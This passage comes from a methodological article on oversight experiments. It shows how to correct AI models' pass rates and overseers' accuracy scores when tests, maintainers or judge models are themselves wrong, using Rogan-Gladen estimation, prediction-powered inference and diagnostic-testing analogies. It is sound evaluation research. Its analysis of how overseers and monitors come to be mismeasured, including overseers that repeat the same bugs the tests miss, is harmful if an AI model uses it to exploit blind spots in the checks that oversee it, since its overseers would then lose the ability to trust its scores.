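When METR divides by 0.68, it treats the maintainers as rejecting some good patches but never accepting bad ones. In the equation p = aθ + b(1 − θ), this means a = 0.68 and b = 0, so θ = p/a. Here θ is the share of patches that deserve to be merged, which is a stricter standard than correctness.

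The maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing AI patches. If they accepted no bad patches (b = 0), the share that deserved acceptance, θ, is 0.39/0.68, or about 57%. If they also accepted 10% of the bad patches, then 0.39 = 0.68θ + 0.10(1 − θ), and θ is only 0.50. Dividing by the 0.68 baseline would then give the models too much credit.

Maintainers do accept bad work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged AI-written changes that were meant to make software faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged contributions from AI agents and found that the odds of a later corrective fix were 1.62 times those for human contributions. Neither study gives a value of b, because neither counts the bad contributions that maintainers rejected. METR's paid reviewers may also have been more careful than maintainers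 usually are.

The division also assumes that all 47 human patches deserved acceptance and that the maintainers were as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. If a project's standards had risen since it adopted the human patches, some of the rejections were justified, the true a is above 0.68, and dividing by 0.68 would raise the models' scores too much. A better design would include patches with known bugs as well as known good ones, so that the experimenter could measure the reviewers' a and b.

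### When reviewers disagree

In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018), 35 professional developers compared 189 machine-generated patches with the original developers' fixes. Five people judged each patch; all five agreed on 118 patches (62%), and a majority agreed on 187. The researchers later asked 11 people who had disagreed with a majority to look again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five of the eight changed their verdict to match the majority.

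The research groups that built the repair tools had already labelled the same patches, and their labels matched the developers' majority verdict for 89%. The two groups gave opposite verdicts on 12 patches, and the tool makers had called ten of these correct, so reviewers with no stake in the result are a safer choice. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that the 35 developers did not maintain the projects, so even a unanimous verdict could miss an unwritten requirement.

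Reviewers agree more when they apply the same written criteria. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, had three Google developers judge 52 patches that had passed the tests for five bugs. When each developer wrote their own criteria, their agreement measured by kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The developers disagreed about the cause of a bug and about whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and sometimes they misread the code. Three new reviewers who shared one set of criteria for each bug reached 0.66. However, a mistake in shared criteria can lead every reviewer to the same wrong verdict.

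Kappa can also look low when nearly all the work is good. Suppose two reviewers agree on 90% of patches. If each approves half the patches, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.80. If each approves 90%, chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is 0.44. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) gives this explanation for a kappa of 0.57 among reviewers who agreed 81% of the time. An audit should report the plain agreement rate alongside kappa.

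For formal statements, *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) splits the judgment into three questions: whether each formal statement means the same as its source sentence, whether every key claim in the source has a formal counterpart, and whether a reader can trace every symbol to the source, its context or a library. Reviewers who can't decide may answer "unsure" and give a reason. Some doubts come from the source material. Zhang and colleagues found that 18 of their 227 textbook statements were false as written or had lost necessary context.

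The experimenter shouldn't drop the undecided cases. If five of the 100 reviewed passes in the running example were undecided, θ could vary by up to 3.5 points depending on how those cases were resolved.

Even a few mistaken verdicts can matter on the side where errors are rare. Suppose reviewers approve 5% of wrong programs. In a sample of 30 rejected programs that are all wrong, they would approve one or two. Scaled up to 300 rejections, about 15 wrong programs would appear correct, adding 1.5 points to θ. Tang and colleagues' formulas assume that reviewers make no mistakes, so their margins do not cover reviewer error. A second reviewer can recheck the surprising verdicts, but should also recheck a random sample of the others. Otherwise, the corrections would all favour the reference.

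### What to hide from the reviewers

Reviewers should not know whether the work passed the tests, what the overseer decided, or who wrote it. METR hid who wrote the patches but told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made the maintainers less likely to look for functional bugs. Reviewers can infer the test results if the sample contains only passes, so the experimenter should mix passes and rejections in random order.

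Knowing who wrote a contribution may also affect a reviewer's verdict. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that, within a project, maintainers merged openly AI-written contributions less often than human ones for nearly every type of change. It found no such gap for contributions whose AI origin was undisclosed. Maintainers may examine work more strictly when they know an AI wrote it, but the openly AI-written contributions may also have been worse because developers had supervised them less closely.

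The same reviewers should judge both accepted and rejected results. In Zhang and colleagues' audits of their own agent, one expert reviewed the accepted statements and three other people reviewed the rejected ones, so a difference in strictness could have affected the comparison. In their audit of another system, three blinded reviewers judged accepted and rejected statements together, and each pair of reviewers agreed on 76–91% of cases.

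## Correct a pass rate for the errors of the reference

Once an audit has measured the reference's error rates, an experimenter can use them to estimate the true rate θ from the observed pass rate p.

The equation from the first section adds together the correct work and the wrong work that the reference accepts:

p = aθ + b(1 − θ) = b + (a − b)θ.

Subtracting b and dividing by a − b gives

θ = (p − b)/(a − b).

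The pass rate would be b if all the work were wrong and a if it were all correct. In the formula, θ is the distance from b to p as a fraction of the distance from b to a. In the running example, b = 0.25, a = 1 and p = 0.70, so θ = 0.45/0.75 = 0.60.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Medical papers use "sensitivity" for a and "specificity" for 1 − b. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula fails when a = b. Such a reference accepts correct and wrong work equally often, so p does not depend on θ.

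*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to language models that judge other models' answers. The paper shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when θ is below b/(b + 1 − a) and too low when θ is above it. With a = 0.90 and b = 0.30, the crossover is at θ = 0.75. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 66%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a 30-point difference between them appears as 18 points.

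The crossover can fall at almost any true rate. With the average error rates that Chambon and colleagues measured, the original programming-contest tests overstate the true rate of nearly any model, while their enlarged, unfiltered suites understate it for any model whose true rate is above about 17%.

### One-sided references and bounds

If the reference never rejects correct work, a = 1 and the formula becomes θ = (p − b)/(1 − b). If the reference never accepts wrong work, b = 0 and the formula becomes θ = p/a.

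The table gives the corrected rate for p = 0.70 under different error rates.

| a | b | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

In this example, a mistake of 0.10 in b changes the answer by five or six points. If the tests reject 5% of correct programs and we assume they reject none, the answer changes by four points.

If only one of the two error rates is known, p still bounds θ. When a = 1, every correct program passes, so θ is at most p. When b = 0, every accepted claim is true, so θ is at least p. If a stronger test suite rejects no correct work, it gives a minimum for b, which tightens the upper bound. With a minimum of 0.15, θ is at most 0.65 in the example.

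These bounds depend on the one-sided assumption. If the tests reject 5% of correct programs and accept no wrong ones, a pass rate of 0.70 means θ is 0.74, which is above the supposed upper bound.

If both rates are uncertain, the experimenter can try a range for each. Raising either a or b lowers the estimate, so the smallest plausible values give the highest θ and the largest give the lowest. If a is between 0.90 and 1 and b is between 0.15 and 0.35, θ is between 0.54 and 0.73. Edwards and colleagues advise discarding any combination that could not have produced the observed p, such as any with b above 0.70 here.

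The correction adds nothing if b comes from the same results it corrects. The top agent in SWE-ABS scored 78.8% on the original tests, with b = 0.44. The formula then gives 62.2%, which is just the agent's score on the stronger tests, because b was measured with those tests. The formula is useful when the experimenter measures b on a smaller set of work and applies it to a larger one.

### A proof example

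Suppose a prover attempts 200 claims, of which 120 are true. It proves 60 of the true claims. It also finds proofs for 6 of the 80 false claims, because their formal statements are unfaithful. Then a = 60/120 = 0.50, b = 6/80 = 0.075 and p = 66/200 = 0.33. The corrected rate is (0.33 − 0.075)/(0.50 − 0.075) = 0.60, almost twice the raw rate.

An experimenter who assumed every accepted proof was sound would use p/a and get 0.66. In a real experiment, nobody would know that 120 of the claims were true, so a and b would have to be estimated from other claims that experts had already settled.

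When a is low, even a small b changes the corrected rate a lot. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automatic check on a chatbot that takes food orders. The check caught roughly a fifth of the recurring problems that human reviewers found. When such a check flags 10% of the chatbot's work, the true share of faulty work is 50% if the check never flags good work and 33% if it flags 5% of good work. Zhang and colleagues assumed the 0% and 5% rates rather than measuring them, so these figures are only an illustration. The same arithmetic applies to a prover that can prove only a fifth of true claims.

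In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula can't recover the true rate from a reference that never accepts anything or never flags anything. If a prover finds no proofs, for example, the estimate is at most zero, even if most of the claims are true but too hard for it to prove.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate has three sources of sampling error: the n pieces of work behind p, the m₁ correct pieces used to measure a, and the m₀ wrong pieces used to measure b. If these samples are independent, Rogan and Gladen's variance formula gives a 95% margin of about

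1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a − b).

Suppose the experimenter in the running example estimated b from 100 programs known to be wrong, and a is exactly 1. The margin on θ is then 0.059, compared with 0.038 if b were known exactly. With b estimated from 100 programs, scoring more of the model's programs could not bring the margin below about 0.045.

Because the correction divides by a − b, the estimate of θ is more uncertain when the reference is poor. In the running example, a one-point error in p becomes a 1.3-point error in θ. If a − b were only 0.10, it would become a ten-point error.

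An error in b shifts θ by about (1 − θ)/(a − b) times the size of the error, and an error in a shifts it by about θ/(a − b) times the size. Measuring b well matters more for a weak model, because most of its work is wrong. If only 10% of a model's programs are correct, an error of 0.05 in b shifts the estimate by about six points, but if 60% are correct, the shift is less than three points.

The corrected rate is much less certain in the proof example than in the tests example. If the experimenter measured a and b on 100 true and 100 false claims, the corrected 60% has a margin of 21 points, so the true rate could be from about 39% to 81%. The raw 33% is clearly too low, since it falls below that range.

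Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which the standard error is larger than the corrected rate. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

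*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticises the estimator for treating the error rates as known. The criticism is fair for how people often use the estimator, but Rogan and Gladen's paper also gave the longer formula above.

That formula has a weakness when an audit finds no errors. If all 100 known-correct programs pass, it treats a as exactly 1, although the true value could be 0.97. Lee and colleagues use Lang and Reiczigel's adjustment to the interval. It adds one acceptance and one rejection to the counts behind each error rate, adjusts p similarly, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. For the running example, with 100 known-correct and 100 known-wrong programs, it gives an interval from 0.54 to 0.66.

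*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested several kinds of interval on about a million simulated data sets. The older methods, including Rogan and Gladen's, missed the true value too often. Lang and Reiczigel's intervals contained it as often as they should.

All these formulas treat each piece of work as independent, but programs written for the same task share tests. The experimenter can allow for this by resampling whole tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole papers in the same way, for a model that judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for the judge's two error rates, and recalculated the corrected rate. They took the interval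 from the spread of the results.

### Estimates below 0 or above 1

The formula gives a negative θ when p is below b, and a θ above 1 when p is above a. For example, p = 0.20 with b = 0.25 and a = 1 gives −0.07.

Sometimes a corrected rate is negative because the sample is small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. They kept the raw rates as their main result.

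The other possible cause is that a and b were measured on work unlike the model's. If the audit used subtle bugs but the model mostly makes obvious mistakes, the measured b will be too high.

Flor and colleagues note that people usually replace a negative estimate with 0 and an estimate above 1 with 1. This is reasonable if the interval around the original estimate reaches the permitted range. If it doesn't, sampling error probably doesn't explain the estimate, and the experimenter should audit the kind of work the model actually produced. Either way, the report should include the original estimate.

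A Bayesian estimate avoids impossible values. Flor and colleagues treat every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first, describe a and b with probability distributions based on the audit counts, and update all three using the observed results. Their estimates were slightly more accurate than Rogan and Gladen's. But a Bayesian method returns a plausible-looking number even if the audit covered the wrong kind of work, so it is still worth checking whether p lies between b and a.

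### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, measures the average error of the reference without estimating a and b. Experts review a random sample of the results. The experimenter calculates how much the reference overstates the true rate in that sample and subtracts that amount from the raw pass rate.

Suppose experts review a random 100 of the 1,000 programs in the running example. They find 60 correct, but 70 pass the tests. The pass rate in the sample is 0.10 too high, so the estimated share of correct programs among all 1,000 is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

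A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the reference's verdicts receive. If the reference is poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the experts' verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the best-tuned version of PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to a weighted average. The average combines the share of correct work among audited passes, weighted by the overall pass rate, with the share among audited rejections, weighted by the overall rejection rate. The earlier audit of 100 passes used this calculation to get 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.60, assuming that every rejected program was wrong.

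Chen and colleagues also prove that, with a random audit and large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the reference is perfect. Their formulas give these margins for the running example, with 100 randomly chosen programs audited and 900 not:

| Method | 95% margin on θ |
|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts alone | 0.096 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.082 |
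| Prediction-powered inference | 0.066 |
| PPI++ | 0.062 |

The gap is much wider when the reference is poor. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also used two language models to predict which of two chatbots' answers people would prefer, and treated 10% of the human votes as the audit. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, too wide to be useful. In those comparisons a − b was between 0.14 and 0.46. The gap is much smaller for a test suite with a − b = 0.75, as the table shows.

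Restricting a and b to plausible ranges can also reduce the uncertainty. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate θ, a and b together, keeping the two error rates within ranges calculated from the audit. On real data, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the results by how confident the judge was. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels. However, if the ranges are wrong, they bias the estimate, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

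### Which audit each method needs

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the results whose true rate the experimenter wants to estimate. If some results were more likely to be selected, the experimenter has to weight the sample to correct for that. A new model generally needs a new audit.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs samples of correct and wrong work, and the reference must err as often on each kind as it does in the experiment. The proportions of the two kinds don't have to match the experiment's, so the experimenter can measure a and b once and apply them to a model with a different true rate, provided that a and b stay the same.

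The weaker model from the first section gets only 100 of 1,000 programs right. If b is still 0.25, its pass rate is 0.325. The Rogan–Gladen estimator recovers the true rate, (0.325 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.10. Correcting the pass rate by subtracting the 0.10 found in the first model's audit instead gives 0.225, more than twice the true rate.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the test set half correct and varied the share of correct work in the audit from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed unbiased, but prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two shares differed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar weakness in its own method, which converts a judge's scores into estimates of quality. It normally needed fewer labels than Rogan–Gladen, but when the audit's true rate differed from the test's, its bias reached 14 points, while the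 Rogan–Gladen bias stayed below one point on average.

Because b can differ greatly between models, an experimenter should check it before reusing it for another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that adapting PPI++ to reuse another model's audit does not avoid this problem, because the adapted formula becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

If the audit sampled passes and rejections at different rates, the experimenter also has to weight the results before calculating a and b. In the earlier audit of 100 passes and 30 rejections, 14 of the 44 wrong programs had passed, so b would be 0.32 without weights. Scaling each group up to its full size gives b = 98/398, or about 0.25.

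If the experimenter can choose how many correct and wrong pieces to audit, the best ratio of correct to wrong under the variance formula is θ√(a(1 − a)) to (1 − θ)√(b(1 − b)), which is rarely an even split. In the proof example, it is nearly three true claims for every false one. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten of each kind to get rough values for a and b.

### When a correction can change a ranking

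If two models have the same a and b, the formula gives

θ₁ − θ₂ = (p₁ − p₂)/(a − b).

As long as a is greater than b, the correction widens the gap between two models' pass rates but cannot change their order. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, pass rates of 0.70 and 0.64 become 0.60 and 0.52, so the gap grows from six points to eight. If a and b are known exactly, the margin of error on the gap grows by the same factor, so the evidence that the first model is better is no stronger than before.

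Correcting pass rates can change the order of two models only if the error rates differ between them. Suppose every correct solution from either model passes (a = 1), but wrong solutions pass 40% of the time for the first model (b = 0.40) and 20% for the second (b = 0.20). Pass rates of 0.70 and 0.66 then become 0.50 and 0.575, which puts the second model ahead. Applying the same correction to all models could therefore not have produced the rank changes in SWE-ABS.

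Using the same error rates for both models can make a comparison worse if their true error rates differ. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge model's scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those scores with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference. The judge was much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers, with an a − b of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

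Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with a separate audit for each model put Gemma ahead by about 15 points, but its interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting a − b with an interval for each model, and making a weaker claim if the values are low or clearly different.

Separate corrections also add noise, which can make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers, using 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw verdicts never produced the correct order, while the corrected rates did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, a better judge for this purpose, the raw verdicts produced it in 86% of splits and the corrected rates in 46%. When the audit grew from 10% to 40% of the data, the corrected rates were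 right in 75% of splits and the raw verdicts in 61%.

The same problem affects experiments that compare two conditions, such as an overseer working with and without a critic. Crayton (2026) shows in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* that the error in the measured difference equals the difference between the two conditions' biases, where each bias is b(1 − θ) − (1 − a)θ. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that these biases cancel. In Crayton's study of how models respond to questions about invented people, places and films, an automatic scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92% of audited responses, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable responses, depending on the prompt.

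For one pair of prompts, the scorer's labels showed a difference of 11.3 points in how often models made unsupported claims. Correcting each prompt's rate separately, with 48 audited responses per prompt, gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton also had the model that supplied the reference labels assess the responses to both prompts for the same 300 combinations of model and question, which gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Reviewing matched cases directly can therefore be more useful than correcting two separate rates when the main question is which condition is better.

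## Correct an overseer's score when the reference is also wrong

An oversight experiment needs to measure how accurate the overseer is, as well as how much of the work is correct. An overseer's true accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right, but the experimenter sees only its score, the share that match the reference. When the reference is wrong about a program, an overseer loses a mark for judging that program correctly and gains one for making the same mistake.

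In the running example, 600 of 1,000 programs are correct, and 100 of the 400 wrong ones pass the tests. Suppose two overseers, Ana and Ben, each accept 540 of the correct programs and reject 320 of the wrong ones, so both have a true accuracy of 86%. Ana rejects 80% of the wrong programs whether or not they pass the tests. Ben rejects all 300 that fail the tests, but only 20 of the 100 that pass.

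| Overseer | Correct programs accepted (of 600) | False passes rejected (of 100) | Failing programs rejected (of 300) | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 540 | 80 | 240 | 86% | 80% |
| Ben | 540 | 20 | 300 | 86% | 92% |
| A perfect overseer | 600 | 100 | 300 | 100% | 90% |
| An overseer who only predicts the tests | 600 | 0 | 300 | 90% | 100% |

Ana's score is six points too low and Ben's is six points too high. An experimenter who chose the overseer with the best score would pick Ben, who repeats every mistake the tests make.

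If the reference is wrong on a share e of the work, and the overseer repeats a share q of those errors, then

score = true accuracy + e(2q − 1).

The score is too high when the overseer repeats more than half of the reference's errors, and too low when it repeats fewer than half. Here e is 0.10, and q is 0.20 for Ana and 0.80 for Ben. The same formula covers false rejections. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes this pattern for classifiers in general, where unrelated errors usually make measured accuracy too low and strongly correlated errors make it too high.

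A very high score can be a sign that the overseer makes the same errors as the tests. An overseer who repeated none of the tests' errors could score at most 90% here, so Ben, who scored 92%, must have accepted at least 20 of the false passes.

### Correct the score when the errors are independent

We can work out Ana's true accuracy from her verdicts if the tests reject no correct programs (a = 1) and her errors are conditionally independent of the tests' errors. Every program that fails the tests is then wrong, and she rejected 240 of those 300, or 80%. Independence implies that she also rejected about 80% of the wrong programs that passed.

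Suppose an audit has shown that 100 of the 700 passes are wrong. Ana probably accepted about 20 of those. She accepted 560 passes in total, so about 540 of them were correct programs, which is 90% of the 600 correct passes. Her uncorrected acceptance rate among passes is 560/700, or 80%. Her corrected accuracy is about 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.86, where 0.80 is the rate at which she rejects wrong programs.

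Ana's corrected accuracy depends on the audit. If experts reviewed 100 passes and found 14 wrong, the true share of wrong passes could be between about 7% and 21%, and the corrected accuracy would range from 83% to 89%.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. Gart and Buck published a general correction in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues another in 1981. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, show that the two corrections are equivalent. Although *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* says that the earlier papers left out too much detail for a reader to check them, the derivation is short.

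Let u be the overseer's acceptance rate of correct work and v its acceptance rate of wrong work. The experimenter observes g, the share of all work that the overseer accepts, and c, the share that both the overseer and the reference accept. With conditionally independent errors,

g = uθ + v(1 − θ)

c = auθ + bv(1 − θ).

Subtracting b times the first equation from the second gives c − bg = (a − b)uθ. From the Rogan–Gladen formula, (a − b)θ = p − b, so

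u = (c − bg)/(p − b).

The same steps give v = (ag − c)/(a − p). For Ana, g = 0.62 and c = 0.56, so u = 0.405/0.45 = 0.90 and v = 0.06/0.30 = 0.20.

The correction can be much larger for proofs. In the earlier example, a prover attempted 200 claims, with a = 0.50 and b = 0.075. An overseer that accepts 90% of the 120 true claims and rejects 80% of the 80 false ones is right 86% of the time. If its errors are independent of the prover's, it scores only 60%, mostly because it is marked wrong when it accepts a true claim that the prover can't prove. The formulas recover the overseer's true rates of 90% and 80%.

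Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers compared a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy. The biopsy detects only 74% of cases and correctly identifies 91% of healthy patients. The cell test appeared to detect 65% of cases, but correcting for the biopsy's errors raised this estimate to 89%.

In their simulations with independent errors, the estimates were accurate at most illness rates, but they could fall below 0 or above 1 when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients were ill. When 1% were ill, the average estimate of a detection rate was over five trillion, because the formula sometimes divided by a number close to zero. An oversight experiment has this problem when nearly all the work is correct or nearly all is wrong. For example, a very strong model produces few wrong programs, so the estimate of v becomes unreliable.

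### Why overseers and tests miss the same bugs

Independence is often a bad assumption because some bugs are harder to find than others. In the earlier example, half of the wrong programs fail on one input in ten and the other half on one input in a thousand. A suite of ten random tests misses 67% of all the wrong programs.

Now suppose an overseer judges each program by running ten random inputs of its own. It catches 64% of the wrong programs that the suite caught, but only 18% of those the suite missed. Their errors are strongly related even though the overseer and the suite chose their inputs separately, because most of the wrong programs that get past one have a rare bug that will probably get past the other.

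Shared methods or evidence can make two tests' errors overlap more. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) gives the example of COVID tests. A laboratory PCR test detects almost any amount of the virus in a sample, so when it misses an infection, the swab probably picked up no virus. A rapid test on a swab from the same part of the body will probably miss the infection too. Vacek made a similar argument in 1985 about two tuberculosis tests that both measure the body's reaction to the same substance.

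This kind of overlap can arise in a coding experiment if the same model writes the tests and acts as the overseer, because it may misread the requirement the same way both times. An overseer who sees the developers' fix may also reject correct programs that look different from it, making the same false rejections as tests tied to that fix.

Improving the reference's accuracy doesn't necessarily make its errors independent of the overseer's. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for dental disease in X-rays, distinguishes independence from accuracy. If an expert labels the same X-ray the AI used, the labels are not independent of that image. A separate three-dimensional scan is independent of it but still misses about a tenth of cases.

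With proofs, errors overlap mainly on true claims, because a short, routine claim is often easier both for a prover to prove and for an overseer to judge. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with the same structure. The reference test never gives a false alarm but detects only half of the cases, while the new test detects 80%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's measured detection rate is 80%, which is correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4 among ill patients, the measured rate is 96%. An overseer scored only on the claims that a weak prover managed to prove could look too good for the same reason.

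The overseer and the proof checker probably share fewer errors from mistranslated statements if the overseer reads only the original claim. If it reads the formal statement instead, it may miss the same mistranslation that let the proof through.

Applying the independence formulas to dependent errors can move a score further from the true accuracy. For Ben, they give u = 1.03, which would mean he accepts 103% of the correct programs. An impossible value is a warning, but the formulas can also give wrong values that look plausible. Suppose Ben had rejected 280 of the failing programs and 40 of the false passes. His true accuracy would still be 86% and his uncorrected score would be 88%, but the formulas would give an accuracy of 97%.

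### Find the range when the dependence is unknown

If the experimenter knows how many passes are wrong but not which ones, they can still bound the overseer's accuracy. Ben rejected 80 of the 700 passes. If all 80 were correct programs, he caught none of the 100 false passes and his accuracy is 82%. If all 80 were false passes, his accuracy is 98%. The same reasoning puts Ana's accuracy between 70% and 90%.

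Obradović proves that bounds of this kind are the narrowest possible without further assumptions. He also shows that the two rates behind them rise and fall together. If Ben accepts 87% of correct programs, he rejects 75% of wrong ones, and if he accepts all correct programs, he rejects 95% of wrong ones. An overseer with the worst value of one rate and the best value of the other could not have produced these verdicts.

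An extra assumption can narrow the range. Obradović defines a "tendency to wrongly agree" as the new test being at least as likely to repeat a reference's error as to avoid it. In the formula for the score, q is then at least one half, so the true accuracy can't be higher than the score. This shrinks Ben's range to 82–92%, but it would put Ana between 70% and 80%, when her true accuracy is 86%. An experimenter therefore needs a good reason to believe that the overseer and the tests usually miss the same bugs before making this assumption.

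Obradović applied the bounds to a widely used rapid COVID test. In the maker's final results, the test missed 15.4% of infections when measured against PCR. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9%, so the measured rate was too favourable.

The bounds can also be too wide to help, especially when b is uncertain. In the running example, if b could be between 0.15 and 0.35, Ben's accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 100%.

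### Why experts should not review only the disagreements

If experts review every case where the overseer and the tests disagree, and correct the tests' verdict where they side with the overseer, the resulting score favours the overseer. Medical researchers call this method discrepant resolution, and the statistician Alula Hadgu criticised it for this bias.

Ana and the tests disagree on 200 programs. The experts find she was right about 80 of them, all false passes that she rejected, so her score rises from 80% to 88%. Ben was right about 20 of his 80 disagreements, so his score rises from 92% to 94%. Both overseers are actually 86% accurate. The review misses the false passes that both the overseer and the tests accepted, 20 for Ana and 80 for Ben, and counts those acceptances as correct.

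If the experts make no mistakes, the revised score equals the true accuracy plus the share of work on which the overseer and the reference are both wrong. The revised score is therefore an upper limit on the true accuracy. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* likewise finds that discrepant analysis usually overstates a laboratory test's performance.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* advises test makers against using a third test to settle only the disagreements. In one example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. An accurate third test matches the new test on eight of the nine disagreements, which raises the new test's apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both original tests are wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agree, so the new test's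 true accuracy is 96.4%.

FDA also points out that agreement would improve even if a coin flip settled the disagreements. The flip would go Ana's way about half the time and raise her score to 90%, which is higher than the 88% she gets from the experts.

To avoid the bias, experts have to review some of the cases where the overseer and the tests agree. Suppose they review 100 of the 620 passes that Ben accepted and find 13 wrong, and 40 of the 80 passes that he rejected and find 10 wrong. If every failing program is wrong, his estimated accuracy is

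0.62 × 0.87 + 0.08 × 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.86,

with a margin of about four points. This estimate needs no assumption about how Ben's errors relate to the tests' errors. A sample of the failing programs would check whether the tests also rejected correct work.

### When assistance looks useless or harmful

Suppose Ben gets help from a critic model that is good at finding rare bugs. He now rejects 80 of the 100 false passes instead of 20, and his other verdicts stay the same. His true accuracy rises from 86% to 92%, but his score falls from 92% to 86%, so the experimenter would conclude that the critic had made him worse.

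A critic's help can also appear to have no effect. If a critic leads an overseer to catch 30 more wrong programs that fail the tests and 30 more that pass them, true accuracy rises by six points but the score doesn't change. A critic that finds only bugs the tests also find gets full credit for them.

Critics can find errors that a reference has missed. McAleese and colleagues report that their critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". If those ratings had been the reference, every one of these discoveries would have counted as a false alarm. But critics also report problems that don't exist, so an experimenter can't assume that an objection to accepted work is right.

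In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) looked at such objections in an AI overseer's verdicts on code. One model explores a project and writes a checklist of what a good patch should do, and another scores each patch against the checklist without running any code. The scores predicted SWE-bench test results fairly well, at 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

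The researchers then used GPT-5 to examine cases from 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Where a patch had passed the tests but got a low mark, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed checklist items as useful objections, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual input. It classified the rest as unhelpful, for example because the checklist required one particular fix. A useful objection doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, and no human checked these classifications against the running code. But if many of the objections are right, 0.886 understates the overseer's performance.

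### Measure the errors separately for each arm

An experiment on assistance has at least two arms, such as overseers with and without a critic. If both arms judge the same programs, a and b are the same in both, but the overseers can repeat a different share of the tests' errors in each arm. Ben repeats 80% of them without the critic and 20% with it.

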